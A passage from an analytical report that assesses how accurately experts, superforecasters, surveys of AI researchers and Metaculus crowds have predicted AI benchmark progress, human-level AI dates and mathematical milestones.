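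The same respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual figure. The starting figure was again out of date, at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew 4.8-fold, while most respondents seem to have expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Respondents overestimated the rise in public concern, however. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, and the result was about 0.6%.

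### The LEAP panel on mathematics and coding

LEAP surveyed more senior people on similar questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. The experts took a median of 44 minutes to complete each survey of five or six questions, and superforecasters took 90.

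At the time of the first survey, in the summer of 2025, the best FrontierMath score was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of experts expected the benchmark to be saturated (a score of at least 90%) by then. According to Todd, the best score reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the end of 2030.

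The experts' forecast implied a sharp slowdown. Going from 19% to 75% over five and a half years multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 13, which is 3.7 doublings, or one every year and a half. Between the summer and the end of 2025, the odds actually doubled about once every four months. Todd's forecast for 2030 was 97%, higher than most. Todd also recalls giving 32% for the end of 2026, though the survey's dates were 2025, 2027 and 2030.

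Murphy and colleagues' summary gives no separate superforecaster median for FrontierMath, but across the first three surveys superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did. This was also true in 2022, when the gap was larger.

The fourth survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, covered LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. OpenAI had released the model on 11 December, while panellists were still answering. The panel's forecast of METR time horizons the following spring also started from an outdated score.

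The LiveCodeBench Pro miss looks worse than it was, because the hard set had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). A model with a one-in-five chance on each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time. If five such models each tried once, there would be a 59% chance that at least one solved five or more. Forecasters therefore do better on questions about the best score on any set if they allow for luck as well as progress.

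Luck cannot fully explain the scores, though. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each problem would score that high only about once in 240 tries. Todd's own forecast was 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average of any group on the panel.

### How long benchmarks last

Forecasters could have used the history of earlier benchmarks to estimate how soon scores on a new one would approach the maximum. The table gives the dates for six benchmarks, along with any forecasts these projects collected for them.

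| Benchmark | Released | First strong score | At or near the top | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 68%, June 2022 | 86%, March 2023 | 57% by June 2022 |
| MATH | early 2021 | 50%, June 2022 | 95%, September 2024 | 13% by June 2022 |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 45%, mid-2025 | 73%, December 2025 | 60% by end of 2025 |
| Cybench | August 2024 | 45%, late 2024 | 82%, December 2025 | 62% by end of 2025 |
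| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | 41%, December 2025 | 94%, September 2026 | 75% by end of 2030 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | mid-2025 | 31%, early 2026 | 98%, September 2026 | – |

A score "near the top" means different things on different tests. Human experts score about 90% on MMLU. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks on OSWorld, so AI had matched them by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the best score from 19% to 31% on Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems that Epoch AI added to FrontierMath. By 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 and described it as saturated.

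Models took about two and a half years to saturate MMLU and about three and a half to saturate MATH. In the summer of 2025, someone extrapolating from only those two cases could have guessed that models would saturate FrontierMath between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That guess is still too late, but it is much closer than the median expert's forecast that a quarter of the problems would remain unsolved at the end of 2030.

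This method also has a weakness, because people remember the benchmarks on which AI companies competed, and scores on those are the most likely to have neared the maximum quickly. Some tests stay difficult, such as the altered images in Steinhardt's contest, so a forecaster who applied the MMLU timetable to every new test would sometimes overestimate progress.

### Ceilings, corrections and hard tests

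Some benchmark problems are faulty, so even a perfect system cannot score 100%. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five.

If all 128 of those problems were unsolvable as originally marked, the highest possible score on the old test was about 57%. If only a third of the test's problems were unsolvable, it was about 67%. The LEAP experts' forecast of 75% was out of reach either way, though neither they nor Epoch AI knew this. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had reported that the models Epoch AI had tested together solved 57% of the problems at least once.

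The correction also accounts for half of the rise in scores from 40% to 94% between December 2025 and September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* shows that the model GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the old test and 67% of the corrected one. The experts' forecast of when AI could solve three-quarters of such problems was still much too slow, because AI passed that point on the corrected test by September 2026. But a fair measure of their error should compare 75% with the corrected scores alone, and not count the whole 54-point rise as progress they missed.

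OSWorld's maintainers replaced or rewrote most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web pages that can change at any time. The AI Digest forecasts from the previous winter were therefore settled on a somewhat different test from the one people had forecast. Revisions may also be why Metaculus cancelled the Tier 4 part of its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which had 143 forecasters and a September 2026 deadline.

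Researchers can convert old scores to new ones if enough models have taken both versions of a test. Costa found six or seven such models in each of two cases, and calculated that researchers would need roughly 23 to 31 models to detect a 10% difference in how fast scores rise on the two versions.

The way people run a test can affect the score as much as the test's contents. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath problems on one attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. The difference was even larger for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI reported 99.9%, while ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% with its own standard software around the model (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A forecast of 65% would have been about 2 points too high by ARC Prize's measurement and 35 points too low by OpenAI's.

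Percentage points also understate forecast errors near the top of a scale. The LEAP experts forecast 75% and the result was 94%, a miss of 19 points, about the same as the AI Digest miss on Cybench. In odds, however, the LEAP experts expected AI to solve three problems for each one it missed, and it now solves almost 16, about five times as many. On Cybench, the actual odds were less than three times the forecast odds.

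Designers also choose tests that current systems fail. Forecasters then write questions about those tests, because a benchmark with scores near the maximum leaves little to predict. This selection makes scores more likely to rise far above forecasts. Systems sometimes fail a new test only because nobody has put much effort into it, and scores jump when somebody does, as happened on LAMBADA and MATH. Forecasters don't ask about the many older tests whose scores have stopped changing, where a forecast of no change would be right.

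Choosing hard tests can also make forecasts too high. As scores on FrontierMath neared the maximum, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a successor of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom picked from 652 for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 a problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four systems solved none. Someone who extended the FrontierMath trend to "the hardest mathematics benchmark" would have predicted a score of nearly 100%.

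### Who missed, and how far ahead

The AI Digest respondents and the LEAP panel both forecast scores on FrontierMath. In the winter of 2024–25, the AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40% within a year. The following summer, the median member of the public on the LEAP panel expected 50% within five and a half years. The public's forecast was only ten points higher, although it covered a much longer period and came after another half-year of results.

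Superforecasters missed by the most in 2022 and experts by somewhat less, while AI enthusiasts were close to right on the scores for 2025. Enthusiasm alone does not explain the difference, because AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it earlier, and Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between them. Following the field closely may have mattered more. The ranking of superforecasters and experts can also change. In the spring 2026 survey described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected slightly longer METR time horizons than experts did.

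The longest-range forecasts have the worst record. Forecasts for about one year ahead missed in both directions, from 38 points too low on MATH in 2022 to seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The tournament's forecasts for about three years ahead and the LEAP panel's five-year forecasts were all too low. One reason is that an error in the assumed rate of progress compounds over time. If a forecaster expects the odds of a correct answer to double every 18 months and they actually double every four months, the forecast odds are too low by a factor of about five after one year and about 130 after three, unless scores approach the benchmark's maximum first.

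Short-range and long-range forecasts are hard to compare fairly because different people made each kind, and nearly all the long-range ones come from one period of fast progress. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead. This evidence is also limited, because most of the tournament's questions came due before or soon after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

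Forecasters improved quickly on a particular benchmark but applied little of what they learned to the next one. Steinhardt's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were good after one bad year. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress on three benchmarks. Two months later its own panel began forecasting LiveCodeBench Pro, and the median expert forecast was again too low. This miss is harder to excuse than the earlier ones because the forecasters could have read about the error beforehand. Not everyone on the panel repeated it, though. A quarter of the superforecasters expected the best score to reach at least 60% by 2030, which the median alone doesn't show.

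## Surveys of AI researchers repeated over the years

The best available check on forecasts of human-level AI is to collect them repeatedly and see when they change. AI Impacts has done this since 2016 with its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which it sends to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The survey also covers single tasks, such as folding laundry or proving a theorem, and the forecast dates for some of them have passed.

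### Four waves of one survey

The survey asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and others forecast the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave and compares it with the earlier ones.

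| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the same two periods, the forecast date for full automation moved almost three decades later, then almost five decades earlier.

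Experts had given dates like 2047 before. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of them in 2012 and 2013, and the median expert put human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, a result that *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats from a book by Bostrom. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than HLMI, so the 2023 forecast was more ambitious. Other researchers ran a follow-up survey in 2019 but changed the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the 2019 data with the other surveys.

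The fourth wave, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the report 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. A delay that long makes a forecast look late even if it was sound when researchers gave it.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that view whether they expected HLMI in 2030 or in 2060, so this result can't be added to the series of forecast dates.

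### What the 13 years amount to

Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone being reached. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and publishes the year in which the average reaches 50%, which is not the same as the typical researcher's answer.

If opinion is split, the year in which researchers' average probability of reaching a milestone hits 50% can shift by decades when a few people change their minds. Suppose 48 of 100 researchers are certain the milestone will be reached in 2040 and the other 52 are certain it will be reached in 2100. The average reaches 50% in 2100. If three of the 52 switch to 2040, it reaches 50% in 2040, and the published date moves 60 years earlier.

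Answers about the full automation of labour come fairly close to this pattern. Adamczewski (2024) re-analysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another near 100%. This split may be why the forecast date for full automation has swung so far in both directions.

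Respondents were less divided about HLMI, but the average curve still rises slowly after the middle, reaching 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. At a constant rate from 2047 to 2110, it would reach 56% in 2060, but such curves usually rise faster at first, so the real figure is probably nearer 60%. The 2022 respondents had put the chance of HLMI by 2060 at 50%. The date for a 50% chance therefore moved 13 years earlier, while the probability of HLMI by 2060 rose by perhaps ten points. The date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027.

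Ten points is not an excessive response to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but researchers had seen strong evidence before ChatGPT. GPT-3 was two years old when the 2022 wave opened, and the surprising record on the MATH benchmark came out during it, yet the HLMI date hardly moved in that wave. ChatGPT was mostly an easier way to use a kind of model researchers already knew, so if its launch changed their forecasts much, they were probably catching up with earlier progress. GPT-4 was a real advance that few people outside OpenAI had seen before its release. The survey can't separate the two effects because both models were released between the same two waves.

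### Other reasons the date might have moved

A change in whom AI Impacts surveyed seems to explain little of the fall from 2060 to 2047. In 2023 it wrote to authors from six venues instead of two, but the respondents who had published at the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, had very similar opinions to the full sample.

The mix of nationalities may have changed too. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a 20-percentage-point rise in their share of the sample would have moved the date by only about two years. Even a change from no such respondents to only such respondents would not have moved it by 13 years.

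A low response rate is harder to rule out as a cause. A reader of AI Impacts' summary objected that, with only 15% responding, those who replied may differ from those who didn't. People whom ChatGPT had excited or alarmed may have been more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by keeping its invitations vague about the subject and offering participants $50. Its checks found no sign of a large effect. Sarma and colleagues note that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. That would make the forecast dates too early in every wave, but it would explain why they moved earlier between two waves only if the effect had grown stronger.

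The wording of the questions has a much larger effect. In 2023 half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a given probability, and their combined forecast was 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and theirs was 34 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks added about 70 years, although an occupation consists almost entirely of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain that gap. The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question did not. Respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before giving a date for all occupations, which may have made them more cautious.

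These differences are larger than the 13-year revision, so the surveys are a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive. They show changes in opinion more reliably, because AI Impacts used the same wordings in both waves and assigned respondents to them at random. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

AI Impacts fits a two-parameter curve to each respondent's three answers, so the curve can't always match all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski instead used curves that match every answer exactly, and the overall result changed very little.

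Replacing the average of the probabilities with their median changed the 50% date much more. With that change, and with the questions about tasks and occupations combined, the date from the 2023 survey became 2073. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was the better method, but the same answers can evidently give either 2047 or 2073. Adamczewski also found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the one for occupations. The choice of method can't explain the fall either, because AI Impacts treated the 2022 and 2023 answers in the same way. The fall might be larger or smaller with the median, but Adamczewski re-analysed only the 2023 wave.

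The most likely explanation is still that researchers changed their minds. It is easier to judge from the tasks whether they should have done so sooner.

### Tasks that have come due

In both 2022 and 2023, researchers forecast when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks. The forecast dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. If each task had been equally likely to move earlier or later, at least 21 would have moved earlier about one time in 18. The new models changed researchers' views of the next decade much less than the headline result for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) suggests.

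Some forecasts moved much earlier between surveys. According to AI Impacts, researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to be able to do their own job about 25 years sooner than those surveyed in 2022 did. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2049, and in 2023 they expected it by about 2030.

The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened. Each date is the year by which the combined forecast gave the task at least a 50% chance of being achieved.

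| Task | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | early 2020s (2016 wave) | still ahead in the 2023 wave |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 (2016 wave) | about the end of 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2027 (2022 wave), 2025 (2023 wave) | about 2023 |
| Build a payment website from scratch | by 2028 (2023 wave) | probably by early 2026 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2045 (2023 wave) | 2026 |
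| Solve a famous open mathematics problem | 2050 (2023 wave), about 2054 (2024 wave) | September 2026 |

Researchers were too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about writing, programming and mathematics. Their Python forecasts trailed progress most clearly. In the 2022 survey they expected AI to be able to write Python code in five years, although GitHub had just begun selling the public Copilot, a tool that wrote Python from a short description. After GPT-4 they moved the date to 2025, but AI had already done it by then.

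The survey's design may be part of the cause. AI Impacts gives each respondent four tasks chosen at random, so a specialist in robot vision may have to predict when AI will write code. It also kept every task from 2016 on the list, even if AI could already do it. Respondents who assumed that every listed task was still unsolved would have given future dates for all of them.

### Thirty years away, then solved

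The largest error concerns mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October 2023 researchers expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing problem of this kind in 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports that the median estimate in December 2024 was about 2054.

On 5 September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of them. It proved that a fluid that starts at rest, obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and is pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed at a point within a finite time. The work took about 88 hours and roughly 10,000 copies of the model, according to a Chinese account of the project (新智元, *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check line by line. A month later, OpenAI published solutions to more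 than 370 open math problems (Kahn, *OpenAI publishes solutions to more than 370 outstanding math challenges*, 2026).

The researchers' forecast was even further off than these dates suggest. AI Impacts told them to count a task as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. OpenAI succeeded in September 2026, so the task had become feasible by about September 2025, nine months after researchers had predicted it was almost 30 years away.

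Researchers probably didn't see a substantial chance of success by 2026, though a 50% date of 2054 doesn't rule that out. In the 2023 wave, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within four years and a 50% chance within 24. A curve of the same shape that reached 50% after 29 years would reach 10% after about five, near the end of 2029. By that estimate, researchers gave AI less than a 10% chance of solving such a problem by 2026. Even Todd gave it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

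Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, called it "pure fantasy".

The forecast was badly wrong, but it didn't follow events as the Python forecasts did. Between the two surveys, AI systems improved at mathematics, reaching silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, yet the predicted date moved four years further into the future. A difference of that size could easily come from having different respondents, since only about 250 people answered each task question in 2023. Researchers seem not to have reacted to that year's progress.

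The answers about mathematics and HLMI also contradict each other. HLMI would do every task better than people, including solving famous mathematics problems, so it can't arrive before AI can solve them. The 2023 respondents put HLMI in 2047 but the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 2050. Different people answered the two questions, and few can have compared the dates.

This contradiction makes it hard to say how much the result should change a forecast of HLMI. HLMI depends on the slowest task, and the 2023 respondents did not expect AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house until 2040. Someone who was wrong about mathematics by 24 years but right about wiring might have little reason to bring the HLMI date forward, but someone who had thought mathematics was the last obstacle should bring it forward a great deal.

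### Asking the same people twice

Almost all the comparisons so far are between different groups of people. LEAP can ask its panel the same question again, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP first did this in spring 2026. It repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. The median expert had originally expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century".

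In a panel of 264 experts and superforecasters, experts raised their forecast of AI's impact by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale over nine months, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most, so their larger revision looks like catching up. Both changes were small, given that AI had passed several of the panel's forecasts during that time.

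With separate samples, changes that small would be hard to tell from noise. Suppose that answers have a standard deviation of σ and that n people answer each time. If the two groups are different, the standard error of the change in the average is

σ × √(2/n)

If the same people answer twice, and their two answers have a correlation of r, it is

σ × √(2(1 − r)/n)

Suppose two surveys each have 200 respondents, the standard deviation of answers is 1.5 points, and the average rises by 0.20. If the surveys use different people, the standard error of the change is 0.15, so the rise could easily be chance. If they use the same people, and each person's two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.07 and the rise is about three times the standard error. The panel is more precise because someone who tends to give high answers does so both times, and this tendency cancels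 out when the answers are compared.

A panel also shows who changed their answers. If the average rises by 0.3 points, everyone may have raised their answer by 0.3, or one person in ten may have raised theirs by three. Individual economic forecasters often over-react to news while their average forecast under-reacts, and surveys that sample different people each time would show only the average. LEAP has included the impact question in only two rounds, and testing whether one revision predicts the next takes at least three.

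In 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 81% or more and another quarter gave it 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. The middle of that range is well above the probability implied by a median date of 2054. The LEAP experts may have learned from developments since December 2024, or they may always have been more optimistic than researchers who publish at conferences. Nobody can tell, because no one asked the same people both times.

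Panels have their own weaknesses, since people drop out and those who stay may be the ones most interested in AI. Murphy and colleagues started with 339 experts, so at least 75 of them are missing from the 264 people in the comparison. Members who remember their earlier answers may stay close to them to look consistent, which would make the revisions too small. Answering regular questions may also lead them to follow AI more closely than other experts do.

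A panel's members also all see the same news, so the 264 revisions count as only one case for judging whether experts usually update their forecasts too slowly.

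## Crowd forecasts and prediction markets before and after major releases

The histories of crowd forecasts and market prices show changes around a release in more detail than a survey run every year or two, which can't show whether researchers changed their minds before or after a new model came out. Members of a forecasting site can revise their forecasts on any day, and traders can move a price within minutes of an announcement.

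### How the numbers form and why they may lag

Metaculus asks each member for a probability or, when the question is about a date, for a spread of probability over the possible dates. Metaculus then takes a median of the latest forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. It ranks forecasters from the one whose forecast has stood longest (n = 1) to the one who forecast most recently, and weights each in proportion to

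e^√n

The site's two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) each have about 1,800 forecasters. With that many, the newest 57 forecasts carry half of the weight, so the crowd forecast can shift after a release as soon as a few dozen people update theirs, even if hundreds of others have forgotten the question.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so the combined forecast stays the same if nobody visits for six months. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* acknowledges that some forecasts "grow stale" and offers members a button to renew them. Many people seldom return. On PredictionBook, an older forecasting site, three people made about half of all the updates.

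Weighting by order also means that the crowd forecast can move when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the person at 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%. Newcomers can also move it, because someone who reads about a new model and forecasts for the first time goes to the top of the ranking.

A prediction market's price moves when people trade. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance will buy a contract priced at 30%, and their buying raises the price until it reaches 50% or they run out of money. A market with few traders can lag behind the news because none of them has looked at it since the news came out.

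Long waits discourage even attentive traders from correcting prices. Suppose a contract pays 100 in five years, costs 70 and has an 80% chance of paying out. Buying it earns an average of 2.7% a year, so a trader who can get 4% from a savings account won't buy it. If the contract paid out next month, buying it would earn an average of 14% in a month, and traders would push the price up. Manifold mostly uses play money, but its traders face the same choice, because play money in a five-year contract can't go into other bets. Prices on distant AI events can therefore stay wrong for years, until the answer is near.

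### Two questions about AGI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is the easier of the two AGI questions. It opened in January 2020 and requires one system to do four things:

- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots that judges mistake for people
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to
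- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game. A company might be able to build such a system but never demonstrate it.

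Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020 and has stricter criteria. The system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it and can send text, images and audio. It must also have expert knowledge in many fields and be able to assemble a model car from instructions. Neither question is about whether AI can replace workers, so neither date is comparable with the survey dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

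Two accounts of how "the Metaculus AGI forecast" changed seem to conflict. In one, the date was 2032 in August 2020, rose to 2047 by October 2021 and fell to 2036 in April 2022. In the other, it fell from 2057 to 2031 in the year to spring 2023.

The first account describes the easier question, because forecasters discussing the fall to 2036 described a system that must solve four tasks, and the harder question had barely opened in August 2020. In spring 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the easier question had stood at October 2042 a year earlier, which matches the six-year drop to 2036 that people were discussing in April 2022. Over the same year, the harder question had fallen from mid-2057 to October 2031, so the second account describes that one.

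### The dates beside the releases

The table combines those reports with dated copies of the two Metaculus pages. The October 2022 entries come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), which analyzes the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts.

| Forecast as of | Easier question | Harder question | Releases around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | – |
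| August 2020 | 2032 | just opened | GPT-3 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | – |
| April 2022 | 2036 | – | PaLM, DALL-E 2 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Gato, in May |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | o3 announcement |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | DeepSeek-R1 |
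| July 2025 | May 2027 | July 2033 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | GPT-5, in August |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | – |

The early entries deserve the least trust because the 2050 date came from only about 20 forecasters. The fall to 2032 is consistent with excitement over GPT-3, and the later rise to 2047 suggests that forecasters over-reacted. One forum member guessed that people had lost confidence because GPT-4 had not appeared.

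The forecast date fell in April 2022 partly because the group of forecasters changed. Within a few days, about 60 people joined the roughly 300 already forecasting on the easier question. If nobody else had revised in the meantime, those 60 would have held 83% of the weight. Newcomers drawn by exciting news probably expect AGI sooner than existing forecasters, so the date could have fallen by years even if no existing forecaster had changed their mind.

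The Metaculus crowd still moved its forecasts well before the general public noticed the progress. Between early spring 2022 and spring 2023, the forecast date on the easier question moved almost 17 years earlier, and about 85% of that shift came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The date on the harder question moved almost 26 years earlier, with about two-thirds of the shift before ChatGPT. The crowd was following research papers, while the HLMI date in the surveys of AI researchers hardly moved until after ChatGPT.

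Metaculus also forecast much earlier dates than the superforecasters did. The tournament asked when a system would arrive that was between the systems in the two Metaculus questions in difficulty. On 31 October 2022 the median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert 2046, though only nine AI experts answered. Metaculus gave 2028 for the easier system and 2040 for the harder one.

But an early forecast can still be wrong. The crowd's date for the easier question, January 2026, has passed, and Metaculus still listed the question as open in June 2026. This was the first of the crowd's AGI dates to come due, and the crowd expected too much. Its forecast might look better to people who require only the abilities, and not a single unified demonstration of them.

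### Always two years away

In December 2024, the Metaculus crowd's forecast for the easier question was 11 December 2026. By June 2026, it had moved to 23 June 2028. The forecast date was about two years away both times, even though AI had improved greatly in between.

This looks irrational but need not be. Suppose the chance that somebody demonstrates a qualifying system is the same every month. If λ is that rate per year, the median date at time t is

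t + (ln 2) / λ

If the demonstration is equally likely at any time, the median forecast stays the same distance ahead until someone gives it. With a two-year median, there is a 59% chance of seeing no demonstration in 18 months, so a wait that long would be unremarkable. A constant rate also implies a 25% chance within ten months and a 75% chance within four years. In December 2024 the crowd's figures for those probabilities were about nine months and just under five years.

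A constant rate makes sense if the main doubt is whether any company will bother, as some forecasters did doubt. It makes less sense if the main doubt is whether AI is good enough, because better models should then raise the rate and bring the date closer. The crowd may have learned in 2025 that ability was no longer the obstacle. Or it may have kept moving the date back as time passed, like a stock analyst who always sets a target 15% above the current share price.

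### Before a release and after it

Finance researchers use event studies to separate early reactions from late ones. They measure the price change separately over the weeks before an announcement, the first day or two, and the weeks after.

Suppose a crowd's forecast date for AGI is January 2040 a month before a release, mid-2039 the day before, January 2037 two days after and January 2035 a month after. Of the five-year fall, 10% came before the release, 50% in the first two days after it and 40% later. The early part suggests that people expected the model or heard rumours of it. The immediate part is surprise, which a rational forecaster should show. Only the later part suggests that the forecast followed progress, because by then everyone could have read the news. Later movement after any single release might reflect fresh news, so researchers average over many announcements and subtract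 the movement seen in ordinary weeks.

Forecast dates recorded weeks or months apart allow only a rough comparison before and after a release. The best example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Metaculus's forecast for the easier question was 2 May 2027 on 18 July and 19 April 2027 on 31 August, 13 days earlier. By late October it was 17 October 2027. Two of those six months reflect the usual drift in the date as time passes, but the other four suggest that forecasters became less hopeful some weeks after the release. A slow reaction to a disappointing model would look like this, though other autumn news could have caused the change.

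OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. By 22 December, the Metaculus forecast for the harder question was January 2032, and two months later it was April 2030. If the first date already included the immediate reaction to o3, the 21-month shift that followed was a late one. But by July 2025 the date had moved 39 months further into the future, more than undoing that shift. Forecasters who were slowly absorbing sound news would not have reversed their response, so over-reaction fits this episode better than a delayed response to progress.

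The rebound may also have a technical cause. In June 2025 Metaculus announced changes to its automatic withdrawal of old forecasts. If many of the early dates on the harder question came from people who had stopped visiting the site, withdrawing those forecasts would have moved the median later.

In 2026 the forecast for the harder question moved unevenly. On 26 February, three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Longterm Wiki, a site that stores copies of pages about AI, recorded a date of April 2033, only two months earlier than the forecast made in October. By 15 March the date had moved seven months earlier, to September 2032, so most of the response came more than three weeks after the release. By June it had moved back to February 2033, even though Anthropic had unveiled Mythos Preview in the meantime.

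Between 20 June and 26 July, the Metaculus forecast for the harder question moved 27 months earlier, to November 2030, and the forecast for the easier one moved almost ten months earlier, to September 2027. Anthropic had announced Mythos 5 on 9 June. If the June copies were up to date, the crowd either took at least a week and a half to respond with its largest move of the year or was responding to something else. New forecasters also joined between the two dates, and the easier question received 65 new comments, so newcomers may again have contributed.

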